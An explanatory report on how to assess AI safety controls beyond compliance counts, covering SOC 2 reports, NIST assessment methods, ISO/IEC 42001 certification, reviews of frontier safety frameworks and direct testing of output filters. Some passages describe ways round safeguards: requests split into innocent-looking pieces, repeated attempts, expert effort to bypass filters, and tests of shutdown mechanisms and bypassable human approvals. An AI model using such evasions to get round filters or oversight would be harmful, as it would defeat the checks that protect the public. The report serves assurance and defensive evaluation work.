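# Measuring the assurance of AI safety controls beyond counts of compliance

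## What a compliance count says and what it leaves out

Organisations that build or run AI systems take measures against the systems' risks, which auditors and security specialists call controls, and report on them to customers, regulators, insurers and their own boards. They often report a compliance count, which is the number or share of listed controls that someone has marked as met, such as 90 of 100. This figure does not show which ten controls failed, who checked the other ninety, how they checked, on which system, or when. Financial auditors and security assessors have long had ways to establish such facts, including tests of whether a control works, sampling rules, severity weights and checks by outsiders. AI evaluators use methods from both fields and add tests of their own.

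The *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "controls" to mean countermeasures that manage information security risks. AI developers need a wider sense, in which a control can be any measure meant to reduce a risk, because many of the harms they worry about involve no stolen data. One example is an output filter, which is software that reads a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks content such as instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Another is a limit on access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A third is a release review, which requires named people to look at the test results and sign before a new model is released. The output filter is also a safeguard, meaning a technical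 control that acts on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. The release review is a rule for people, and it does little good if they sign without reading the results.

### How a count comes about

A control framework is a published list of the controls that its drafters think a certain kind of organisation should have. The AI Controls Matrix is a large framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards. *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) has 243 control objectives, each a short statement of something an organisation should do, in 18 domains that range from encryption to human resources. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports 247 objectives for the newer version.

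The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers all three example controls. Its Output Validation control requires a company that trains models to "validate, filter, modify or block" outputs that show adversarial patterns, failures or unwanted behaviour. The auditor also confirms that the identity and access policy restricts who can reach weights, datasets and fine-tuning tools. For releases, the auditor checks that the company documents its approvals for putting a model into use and ties them to particular roles.

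Bregkou describes four steps: the organisation identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that apply to its role, puts them in place, and then assesses itself with a questionnaire of 320 questions. The Alliance's own sample question in the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and the questionnaire also has a section for justification and evidence. The answers determine each control's compliance status, in the simplest case "compliant" or "not compliant". Adding up these statuses gives the count, which leaves out most of the information in the completed questionnaire.

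The compliance rate also depends on which controls are counted. A developer that meets 90 controls and misses 20 has a rate of 82%. If it decides that ten of the missed controls do not apply to it, the rate rises to 90% without any change to the system.

A compliance count is still useful. A questionnaire costs much less than an audit, and each "no" shows something to fix. NIST puts identifying an organisation's controls before assessing whether they work, which seems the right order. Rough tools can also help people get started. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 publicly available tools for checking an AI system against the European Union's AI law. It concluded that they lower the threshold for initial compliance, but warned that a poor one can give developers false confidence.

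Buyers can also use compliance counts to compare suppliers. The Alliance runs a public registry of assessments under its STAR for AI programme, and *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* recommends the listings to procurement teams as a consistent basis for judging suppliers. But counts are comparable only if they use the same framework, the same version and roughly the same selection of controls. In Bregkou's own mapping, 50 of the matrix's 247 controls have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none, mostly because the Act leaves ordinary infrastructure security to others. Against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, the figures are 145, 97 and 5. Scoring 90% on one list is therefore a different achievement from scoring 90% on another, and one score can't be converted into the other.

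### Compliance, assurance, safety and risk

Readers of a compliance count usually want assurance. NIST, following an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and adds that people obtain it relative to specific claims and through credible evidence. "Our AI is secure" is too vague for any evidence to settle, and even a precise claim gives no assurance until someone has evaluated the evidence for it.

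Compliance means that an organisation's practices meet a written requirement. Safety concerns whether the system's behaviour in the world causes unacceptable harm. Risk is how likely a future harm is and how bad it would be. Under NIST's definition, a risk assessment covers threats and vulnerabilities as well as the protection that controls provide.

Safety, compliance and assurance can easily occur separately. A filter may stop every dangerous answer without ever having been tested, so the system is safe in that respect but there is no assurance of it. A company may comply with a requirement to have an output filter by installing one that misses anything written in Welsh. A careful test may also provide high assurance of an unfavorable claim, such as that a filter blocks only 60% of attacks.

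### Two developers with the same count

Suppose two AI developers, North and South, use the same list of 100 controls, of which ten are critical, thirty important and sixty minor. Each reports complying with 90 of them. North fails ten minor controls, while South fails six critical controls and four important ones.

| | Critical controls met (of 10) | Important controls met (of 30) | Minor controls met (of 60) | Total | Who determined the statuses |
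|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 | North itself |
| South | 4 | 26 | 60 | 90 | An outside party |

The last column matters as much as the others. North's statuses are all self-declared, which means that North stated them and no outsider checked them. South's are all independently verified, meaning an outside party determined them from evidence it examined.

The table shows North as much better protected, but an outsider has less reason to believe what it says about North than what it says about South. South's customers have good grounds to think that six critical controls do not work. That is alarming, but they can act on it by refusing the product or demanding repairs. North's customers have only the company's word that its controls work. Which company is safer depends on how many of North's forty critical and important statuses would survive a check, and readers can't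 learn that from the two compliance counts of ninety.

### From "90% compliant" to "well protected"

Someone who reads "90% compliant" and concludes "well protected" relies on six premises, probably without noticing most of them:

1. The controls matter equally, or nearly so.
2. A compliant control is an effective one.
3. The statuses are true.
4. Whoever checked looked at enough cases.
5. The results apply to the system as it runs now.
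6. The list covers the risks that matter.

Anyone with the list can examine the premises of equal importance and coverage. Examining the others requires evidence from inside the auditee, the organisation whose controls are being assessed. If any premise is false, the inference fails, although its conclusion may still be true.

A plain count treats every control as equally important. The Alliance's matrix has one control for a clean desk policy, which keeps confidential material out of sight in empty workspaces, and one for Output Validation, so a company can make up for lacking the second by having the first. The count also depends on how finely the drafters divided each subject. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a third-party listing of the control titles, shows 21 controls for encryption and 13 for model security. Twelve of the encryption controls deal with cryptographic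 keys, from generation and rotation to archival and recovery. A company that manages its keys well and neglects its models would score higher than one that does the opposite, only because the drafters divided encryption into more controls.

Controls also differ in kind. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, points out that a policy on securing the training pipeline sets an expectation but does not itself prevent an attack, even if its title suggests that it does. A compliance count adds this policy to controls that do prevent attacks. NIST's measurement guide treats sorting things into categories as a way of gathering data and reserves the word "measurement" for true quantities. "Compliant" is a category, so a count of ninety compliant controls would measure protection only if each control provided about the same amount. Weighted scores are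 meant to account for differences in how much protection controls provide.

NIST's glossary defines a control assessment as determining how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A "yes" on a questionnaire may show only that a control is implemented correctly, or not even that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lets organisations answer "yes" for controls with minor gaps if they document the gaps and set a date for closing them. This is a sensible way to encourage improvement, but a published "yes" can then include a known weakness that the total doesn't show.

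In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to measure the gap between conforming and being well assured. They created audit records for a fictional fleet of autonomous vehicles and judged each record against ISO/IEC 42001. They then scored the same practices on other questions, such as whether the organisation carries them out consistently, monitors them and improves them. Of the records, 89.9% conformed, but only 34.3% of those (about 31% of all records) reached the high-assurance category. Under other definitions of the category, between 22.4% and 46.2% of the conforming records reached it. Because the fleet is synthetic and the researchers devised the scoring rules themselves, these percentages should not be applied to real companies. They do show that an organisation can honestly report a compliance rate of about 90% when the evidence behind it is rather thin.

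**True statuses.** At the lowest level of STAR for AI, a company publishes its self-assessment without a third-party audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this sort of arrangement as companies "checking their own homework" and point to its poor record in other industries. Dishonesty is a real risk where a "yes" helps to win contracts, but honest error may be just as common. For example, a security team can believe that access to every copy of the weights requires two-person approval because it has forgotten a backup from last spring. All ninety of North's passes depend on the premise that the reported statuses are true. South's depend on it less, as long as the outside party was competent and free to report what it found.

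Many controls operate repeatedly, so an assessor needs to examine enough cases. A developer may hold forty release reviews in a year, and an assessor who reads three files and finds three signatures has no direct evidence about the other thirty-seven. For secure development, the Alliance tells auditors to obtain a complete inventory of models, compare it with training logs and deployment records, and then draw a "representative sample". The comparison is needed because a model missing from the inventory cannot appear in any sample drawn from it. Output filters raise the same difficulty, since a few hundred test prompts have to represent everything that users will type. How many cases are enough is a question for audit sampling.

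A compliance count may not describe the system as it runs now. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", because developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change what they do. Many controls in the matrix call for review at least once a year or after significant changes, so the timing of a review can depend heavily on who decides whether a change was significant. If a developer tests its filter in March and replaces the model behind it in April, the control may keep its "compliant" status until the following March without anyone checking the new combination. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings include their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A bare count includes no assumptions and usually has no date.

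A compliance count does not show whether the list of controls covers all the risks, so a system can score perfectly on an incomplete list. One reason lists miss risks is that they treat controls one at a time, while accidents often involve several. According to Surve and colleagues, in the Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023 the car lost track of a pedestrian beneath it, its control logic chose to pull over anyway, and the remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over. Investigators also found faults in how the company reported the incident. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the related mistake of judging one component in isolation and taking the result for the whole.

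Other risks may be missing from the list. The Cloud Security Alliance is adding to its matrix for this reason. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) announces new controls "where critical gaps exist" for dangers such as the loss of human oversight. It describes many existing controls, across frameworks generally, as too abstract to validate or too static to capture how a system behaves while running. The Alliance wants tests of whether a shutdown mechanism works under pressure, for instance, and whether anyone can bypass a required human approval.

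Developers' own safety plans are also weak on preventing loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published plans of 12 AI companies against a list of criteria. Among the criteria for treating risks, the lowest scores were for assurance processes, the evaluation's term for measures against loss of control. OpenAI scored 30% and the other companies scored between 0% and 22%. These scores cover only the published documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* is scheduled for pilot audits in 2027 and completion in December of that year. Until then, a developer can meet every control in the existing matrix without meeting any of the new ones in the annex.

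## What makes a control effective and how auditors gather evidence of it

A developer that marks a control "compliant" may mean that the control exists, that it is well designed, that it worked throughout some period, or that it reduces harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Auditors distinguish design effectiveness, which is whether a control would meet its objective if it worked as described, from operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked as designed throughout a stated period. Outcome effectiveness is how much the control reduces the harm or failure it targets.

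### One output filter, four claims

Suppose North, the developer with ninety self-declared passes, has an output filter meant to stop its main model from giving instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The filter is a small model that scores the danger of each answer and blocks any that score above a threshold.

To confirm that the filter exists, an assessor can check the configuration of the live service and send a harmless phrase that North has set the filter to block. The assessor also needs a list of the routes by which answers reach customers, because the filter may not cover all of them. For example, North may have a chat app, an interface for customers' software and a batch service that handles thousands of requests overnight, but run the filter on only the first two.

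To judge the design, an assessor needs North's written objective, a description of how the filter works, and someone who knows biology. The assessor checks which kinds of instructions and which languages the filter covers, and whether it reads the whole conversation or only the latest answer. If it reads only the latest answer, a user could ask for a protocol in ten innocent-looking pieces. The assessor also checks whether North's service blocks everything or lets everything through when the filter crashes. The assessor can settle most of this before the filter starts running.

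Auditors judge operating effectiveness from the filter's logs and from records of threshold changes, outages, and how staff responded to alerts. Suppose engineers turned the filter off for nine hours in May because it was slowing the service down. It still ran 99.8% of the time from January to June. But if North sends out two million answers a day at an even rate, 750,000 went out unchecked during those nine hours.

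To test the claim that the filter reduces harm, assessors need to compare what happens with and without it. Suppose testers send 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions. The main model refuses 980 of them by itself, and the filter blocks 15 of the 20 harmful answers that remain. The filter stopped 75% of the harmful answers it received and cut the number reaching users from 20 per 1,000 requests to 5. If North later trains the main model to refuse 999 of the 1,000, the same filter will have only one harmful answer left to block. These figures count harmful answers rather than harm, because some users could find the same instructions elsewhere and others could not carry them out. Nobody can count the outbreaks that a filter prevented, so assessors have to rely on indirect evidence such as the results of adversarial tests, in which testers try to get past the filter.

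A control can satisfy one claim and fail another. A badly designed filter can run all year without interruption, and a crude keyword filter that fails a design review may still stop most careless users. NIST's stated aims for its control assessments cover existence, design and outcomes, but not operation over time. Accountants who audit company controls pay close attention to operation over time, but they usually don't measure harm.

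### SOC 2 reports

The SOC 2 report is the standard example of separating a control's design from its operation. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that certified public accountants write about companies that run systems for others. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains that SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 and SOC 3 cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and SOC 3 is written for general readers.

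A SOC 2 report comes in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

If a Type 1 report dated June 30 covered North's filter, the accountant would study the filter's design and confirm that it was in place, but would not consider the nine-hour outage in May. In a Type 2 report covering January to June, the outage would count as a deviation, meaning a case in which a control did not work as required, if it fell within the accountant's sample. A Type 2 report is much better evidence that a control works reliably. A supplier that advertises "a SOC 2 report" could have either type.

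The filter might not be in scope at all. The company writes its own controls and its own commitments to customers, and the accountant judges them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover five subjects, and none of them is dangerous content. Processing integrity comes closest, but it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and a model could meet that standard while explaining accurately how to culture a pathogen. A Type 2 report can be good evidence about who had access to model weights if the system description includes where the company stores them, but it usually won't cover harmful answers.

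Accountants are working on reports that would cover more. In *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects engagements about what an AI system does to be more likely at developers, and those about governance to be more likely at businesses that use the systems. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, describes a stage of "scope negotiation", in which the vendor works out which risks it is trying to control before anyone chooses the criteria. Much of what the report can show therefore depends on what the vendor decides before the examination starts.

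### Examine, interview and test

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2022) gives an assessment procedure for each control in NIST's security catalogue. When NIST released the draft (NIST, 2021), it said that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the procedures for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information.

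The procedures use three methods: examining, interviewing and testing. Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing something, such as a policy, a log or a running mechanism. An assessor examines North's filter by reading its design document or watching its monitoring dashboard. Interviewing means talking to the people involved, for example asking the engineer on call what happens when the filter crashes. Testing means exercising a mechanism or an activity under specified conditions, such as crashing the filter on purpose, and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

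Each method has two attributes, depth and coverage. NIST's glossary entry *depth* defines the first as the rigour and level of detail with which the assessor applies the method. Coverage is the method's breadth, meaning how many things of each kind the assessor looks at and which ones. Both are graded basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which introduces a set of worked examples for assessors, assigns a verb to each depth of examination. For testing, the grade depends on how much the tester knows about the inside of the system. NIST's *black box testing* explains that basic testing assumes no such knowledge, while for comprehensive testing NIST assumes explicit and substantial knowledge.

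| Grade | Reading a document | Watching a control at work | Testing a control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Review: look for the required content and obvious errors | Observe: see whether it appears to operate as intended | With no knowledge of its internals | A representative sample |
| Focused | Study: read in more depth | Inspect: add active investigation | With some knowledge of its internals | The basic sample, plus specific items that matter to the objective |
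| Comprehensive | Analyse: examine thoroughly and in detail | Analyse: add detailed study of what the watching turned up | With substantial knowledge of its internals | A larger sample still |

In a basic test of North's filter, the assessor might send it prompts as an ordinary customer would. In a comprehensive test, the assessor would also have the filter's code, threshold and training data, and could use them to target its gaps. Both assessors could truthfully write "tested" in their reports. In the 2022 edition, a basic assessment is only meant to establish that controls are in place and free of obvious errors. A focused one gives more grounds for confidence that they operate as intended, and a comprehensive one gives grounds for confidence that they do so consistently over time. A reader who doesn't know the grade can't tell which of these conclusions the assessor's work supports.

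Before applying any method, the assessor divides the requirement into determination statements, each either true or false. For example, privileged accounts give their holders special powers over a system. Ross and Pillitteri divide a requirement about these accounts into three statements: the organisation has defined who may have them, only those people have them, and those people use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. An organisation could easily meet the first two and fail the third, because administrators find switching accounts tiresome.

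Assessors mark each statement "satisfied", meaning the result is fully acceptable, or "other than satisfied". The second label covers potential anomalies, but Ross and Pillitteri also use it where the assessor could not get enough information to decide. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, whereas a team filling in its own questionnaire may be tempted to answer "yes" because it knows of no problems. The drawback is that the same label covers both a broken control and an unanswered request for documents, so readers need the explanation beside it to know whether the control needs repair or the assessor needs more evidence.

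Ross and Pillitteri let the organisation and its assessor choose the methods, and set no expected number of methods or documents. This is sensible because a clean desk policy doesn't need the same effort to assess as a filter for pathogen instructions. But two organisations can both report an assessment under NIST's procedures after doing very different amounts of work.

### Following one control through the procedure

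Dual authorization is a control that requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. It suits model weights, because a single dishonest or careless employee could otherwise copy them. The draft of *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) sets out a procedure for assessing this control, and the final edition came out in May 2026 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). The draft procedure's two determination statements are that the organisation has defined which commands or other actions require dual authorization and that the system enforces it for those actions.

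Suppose an assessor applies this to South, the developer whose statuses an outside party determined. South lists three actions: copying weights out of the secure store, changing who may read them, and turning off the alarm that reports large transfers. South has defined the actions, which satisfies the first statement.

For the second, the assessor starts by examining documents and settings. The draft suggests the access control policy, system design documents, configuration settings and the list of approved authorizations, among others. The assessor compares them for discrepancies and might find, without accessing the weights, that South's policy requires approval from two people on different teams while the configuration accepts any two accounts.

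Auditors next interview system administrators, developers and security staff. A useful question is what they do when a server fails at three in the morning and only one of them is awake. The auditors may learn of an emergency account that no policy document mentions.

The assessor then tests the mechanism with a dummy file in place of real weights. The first attempt to copy the file uses one approval, the second uses two approvals from accounts that belong to the same person, and the third uses the emergency account. The system should refuse all three. If it refuses the first two and allows the third, the assessor marks the second statement "other than satisfied", and South knows it has to repair how the system handles the emergency account.

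This procedure could still miss a gap. Suppose South closes the emergency account and passes, but has never listed restoring a backup as an action that needs two people. The system enforces dual authorization for every listed action, so South satisfies both determination statements, but one administrator can still restore last spring's weights onto another machine. The statements depend on the organisation's own list, and a shorter list is easier to satisfy. To catch the problem, the assessor has to compare the list with the objective, which is that nobody should be able to take the weights alone. This comparison assesses design effectiveness, and it requires some knowledge of how AI developers store and move their models.

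The tests also took place on one day. To find out whether dual authorization worked over six months, the assessor could check all the exports recorded in that time, or a sample of them, for two valid approvals each. The assessor should start from the exports rather than the approvals, because an unapproved export has no approval form and a search of the forms would miss it.

### What makes evidence reliable

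The check on exports depends on a complete log. If the log leaves out the backup store, or if someone paused the logging for a weekend, the assessor can match every entry to two approvals and still miss a theft. Such gaps are easy to overlook because nothing in the log shows that entries are missing. Before relying on the log, the assessor needs to gather evidence that it is complete, for example by making a few test exports from each store and confirming that all of them appear.

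Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee. A cloud provider's own record of transfers is harder for South's staff to alter than a spreadsheet they keep themselves. But an outside source can still be unreliable if it is poorly informed or has reasons to please the auditee.

It also helps if the assessor obtains the evidence directly. NIST distinguishes watching a mechanism from reading someone else's documentation of it. Suppose an assessor is checking whether North's filter ran throughout June. The head of safety could confirm it in an interview, or a member of staff could send a screenshot of the dashboard. But a screenshot shows only one moment, chosen by the sender, and might come from the test system rather than the live one. An assessor who queries the live logs avoids both problems, although the logs may still be incomplete.

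Reliable evidence can also be irrelevant. A perfect record of the filter's running time supports the claim about operation, but it is not evidence that the filter recognises dangerous protocols.

Interviews can also be unreliable. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that employees may withhold or alter information because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. Employees do sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, though. The paper also cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. That is a benefit of auditing, but it makes an announced visit a poor guide to how employees normally work. Assessors can compare what they see with records from before the visit was announced.

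### The AICPA's proposed rules on evidence

In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed changes to its attestation standards, which accountants follow when they report on something other than financial statements, such as the controls in a SOC 2 report. An examination under these standards gives reasonable assurance, and a review gives limited assurance, which is a lower level of confidence and needs less evidence.

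According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, accountants would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of the information they use as evidence in both examinations and reviews, though with much less work in a review. Only an examination would also require them to obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and to consider whether it is precise and detailed enough. In an examination of South's dual authorization, the accountant would have to check that the export log was complete, but in a review the accountant could rely on it after a lighter evaluation.

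The proposals also drop the term "review evidence", which might suggest that reviews rest on an inferior kind of evidence. The intended difference is in how much evidence the accountant needs. Questioning management would still not be enough on its own, even for limited assurance. Reviews normally combine it with analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's. Where the subject isn't numerical and such comparisons are impracticable, as with many AI controls, the accountant would have to use other procedures.

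Another change would set requirements, in both kinds of engagement, for using the work of a specialist whom management has hired. An examination would also have requirements for using information that another person has reported on. Few accountants can judge whether a paragraph would help someone grow a pathogen, so an engagement about North's filter would probably depend on a biosecurity laboratory's results. If North hired the laboratory, the accountant would have to address that explicitly.

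The Government Accountability Office, which sets the standards for auditing US government bodies, replied to the proposals in June. GAO (2026) agreed with the approach to evidence in examinations and with dropping "review evidence". But it was concerned that the new requirement for reviews is so similar to the one for examinations that accountants may do the same evaluation for both. That would blur the difference between the two levels, and customers might pay for examination work on a review.

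Existing rules for examinations already require evidence that information from the auditee is accurate and complete, so careful accountants may not have to change much. The AICPA expected to adopt the revisions in 2027, and according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, they would take effect for engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

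Auditors using these methods need criteria to measure an organisation against. For AI, the most prominent international choice is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set objectives and work towards them. The standard requires an AI policy, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, reviews by top management and the correction of failures. An annex lists 38 reference controls. The organisation decides which it needs and justifies its choices in a statement of applicability.

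A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In the first, the auditors read its documents and decide whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, they use interviews, records and observation to find out whether the company follows its own system and whether the system meets the standard. The company has to deal with any failures, which auditors call nonconformities, and serious ones delay the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

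ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which already requires impartiality, competent staff and a consistent audit process. The newer standard adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know and how to calculate audit time. National accreditation bodies can check certification bodies against these requirements. A certificate from an unaccredited body may look much like one from an accredited body, so a buyer should find out who accredited the issuer.

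ISO/IEC 42006 makes the audits more trustworthy, but auditors still assess how the organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. Suppose North decides that its filter should block at least 60% of harmful answers, measures 62%, records the result, discusses it at a management review and plans to improve. North may conform fully on this subject, while a competitor that sets a target of 99% but forgets to hold its management review has a nonconformity to fix. If the auditors read the filter's test results, they do so mainly to see whether North carries out and uses the evaluations it planned.

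A certificate is still evidence that a company regularly looks for problems, which makes it more likely to find them. *A new frontier* describes ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as guides to governance processes. In the same article, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY says that auditors need to supplement such frameworks, because an AI system that performs heart surgery requires a very different level of precision from one that books a holiday.

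### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

NIST is writing more specific lists of controls, called overlays. Each is a selection from its general security catalogue, with adjustments and guidance for a particular kind of system. The AI project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of September 29 instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays still cover the same ordinary AI systems, not future machines smarter than people, and NIST has left its earlier documents unchanged.

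The project proposes five use cases: adapting and using generative AI such as a chatbot, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and security controls for AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. It invited comments on the outline by February 13, to consider for a first public draft. As of its October update, the project page still listed no public draft of any overlay, so assessors have no final overlay to audit against.

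When the overlays appear, assessors should be able to reuse much of NIST's existing procedure, because the controls come from the same catalogue. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, which clearly includes preventing the theft of model weights. But a chatbot that gives a paying customer instructions for growing a pathogen may not breach any of the three, so even with a complete set of overlays, assessors may have to rely largely on other standards for North's filter.

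### Reviewing a developer against its own safety framework

For such dangers, the most specific commitments are often in developers' own published safety plans, known as frontier AI safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues propose that outside reviewers check whether companies follow these frameworks, and sort the information a reviewer could use into four kinds.

| Kind of source | What it can show | Examples | Confidentiality |
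|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Public to medium |
| Procedural | How it puts its policies into practice | Process documents, approval emails, internal reports | Low to medium |
| Operational | How staff carry out the procedures day to day | Staff interviews, attendance at meetings, walkthroughs | Low to high |
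| Technical | What the models and infrastructure do | Evaluation results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Mostly high |

The table shows why companies may prefer a shallow review. Structural sources are easy to provide and reveal few secrets, but they are mostly evidence of intentions. The technical sources that could show whether a safeguard works are also the most attractive to a thief. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that the least demanding review they suggest, which uses only structural sources, would provide limited assurance of actual compliance. Their most comprehensive version uses all four kinds of source. A reader who learns only that a review took place can't tell which version it was.

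The reviewer also needs a way to check the promises in the framework. One option is to grade each promise as it stands, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Another is to use a control framework, which translates each promise into an objective and several controls. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after a model's release. Their five mock controls include appointing two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and notes any deviations.

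A process-maturity framework instead grades how well established each process is on five levels: reactive, repeatable, defined and managed, sustained, and optimized. The company sets a target for each process, often the third level, and complies with a promise if the relevant processes reach their targets. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, the third level requires a fully described forecasting process that staff follow consistently and managers use in their decisions.

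The control framework seems the better choice for an outside review. Controls are easier to test, and companies can draw on existing standards and expertise. Homewood and colleagues also use a control framework, rather than a maturity framework, in both of their more demanding versions. But its yes-or-no answers produce another compliance count. North could appoint its two monitors and hold every quarterly review even if its safety case contained a serious mistake. Maturity levels show more about how regularly a company does something, but they can also miss whether it does it well. In the forecasting example, tracking forecast accuracy comes in only at the fourth level, above the usual target, so a company could reach its target with forecasts that are consistently wrong.

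Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company does what its framework promises, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A company can pass a compliance review because it promised very little, or because its promises are so loosely worded that almost any conduct fulfils them. One of their examples is a clause in Anthropic's framework of the time, which said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about capabilities and safeguards. No reviewer could find a breach of that clause, because the company complies with it whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that would trigger a consultation.

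Compliance reviews are easier to agree on because the company has already written down the standard, whereas an adequacy reviewer has to defend a view of how much risk is acceptable. Compliance reviews also catch companies that publish a careful plan and then ignore it under pressure to release a model. But the two reviews can reach opposite results about the same safeguard. If North's framework promises only "an output filter for biological risks", a compliance reviewer can pass a filter that misses half of the dangerous answers it receives. An adequacy reviewer would have to ask for the filter's miss rate and decide whether it is low enough given the model's capabilities.

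## Testing AI safeguards directly

To learn how many dangerous answers North's filter misses, someone has to send it dangerous answers and count the ones that get through. The resulting rate can distinguish between two filters that are both marked "compliant". Rates also show whether a repair worked or a safeguard is getting worse.

### Misses, false alarms and effort

The miss rate is the number of harmful items a safeguard lets through, divided by the number it receives. North's filter let through 5 of the 20 harmful answers it received in the earlier test, so its miss rate was 25%.

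Any filter can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so testers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the safeguard blocks. On a large service, even a low false-alarm rate can mean many blocked harmless answers. Suppose that 20 of North's two million daily answers are dangerous, and that the filter blocks 15 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 2,000 harmless answers a day, and staff who review the blocked answers will find that fewer than 1% are dangerous.

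Lowering either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate usually raises the other. If North lowers the danger score at which the filter blocks, the miss rate might fall to 10% while the false-alarm rate rises to 1%, or 20,000 harmless answers blocked a day. If a developer quotes the miss rate from one setting and the false-alarm rate from another, the pair doesn't describe how the filter performs at either setting.

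Both rates also depend on what the graders count as harmful. If an answer gives four correct steps of a ten-step protocol, a strict grader may count it as a miss and a lenient one may not. Evaluators should therefore publish the grading rule with each rate.

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which a system gives a harmful answer. Testers can measure it with the safeguards off (before mitigation) and with them on (after mitigation). In North's test of 1,000 requests, the filter cut this rate from 2% to 0.5%. But North had already trained the model to refuse, which is also a mitigation. A version without that training might have answered 900 of the 1,000 requests, which would make the "before" figure 90%. North needs to state which safeguards it turned off.

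None of these rates accounts for repeated attempts. If a safeguard misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A better measure for determined attackers is expert effort, meaning the time that people with stated skills and access need to find a reliable way past the safeguard. For example, a test might find that two specialists with ordinary customer accounts needed 30 hours. This figure covers only the first discovery. If the specialists published their method, the next person might need ten minutes, so it also matters how quickly the developer notices and closes the gap.

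### A good average with a serious gap

Suppose South has a general output filter, and testers send it 1,000 harmful answers in four categories.

| Category | Harmful answers sent | Blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 396 | 1% |
| Malicious software | 300 | 294 | 2% |
| Conventional weapons | 250 | 245 | 2% |
| Dangerous pathogens | 50 | 15 | 70% |
| All categories | 1,000 | 950 | 5% |

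South's filter misses 70% of harmful answers about pathogens, but South can truthfully report that the filter blocks 95% of harmful answers overall, because only one test answer in twenty was about pathogens.

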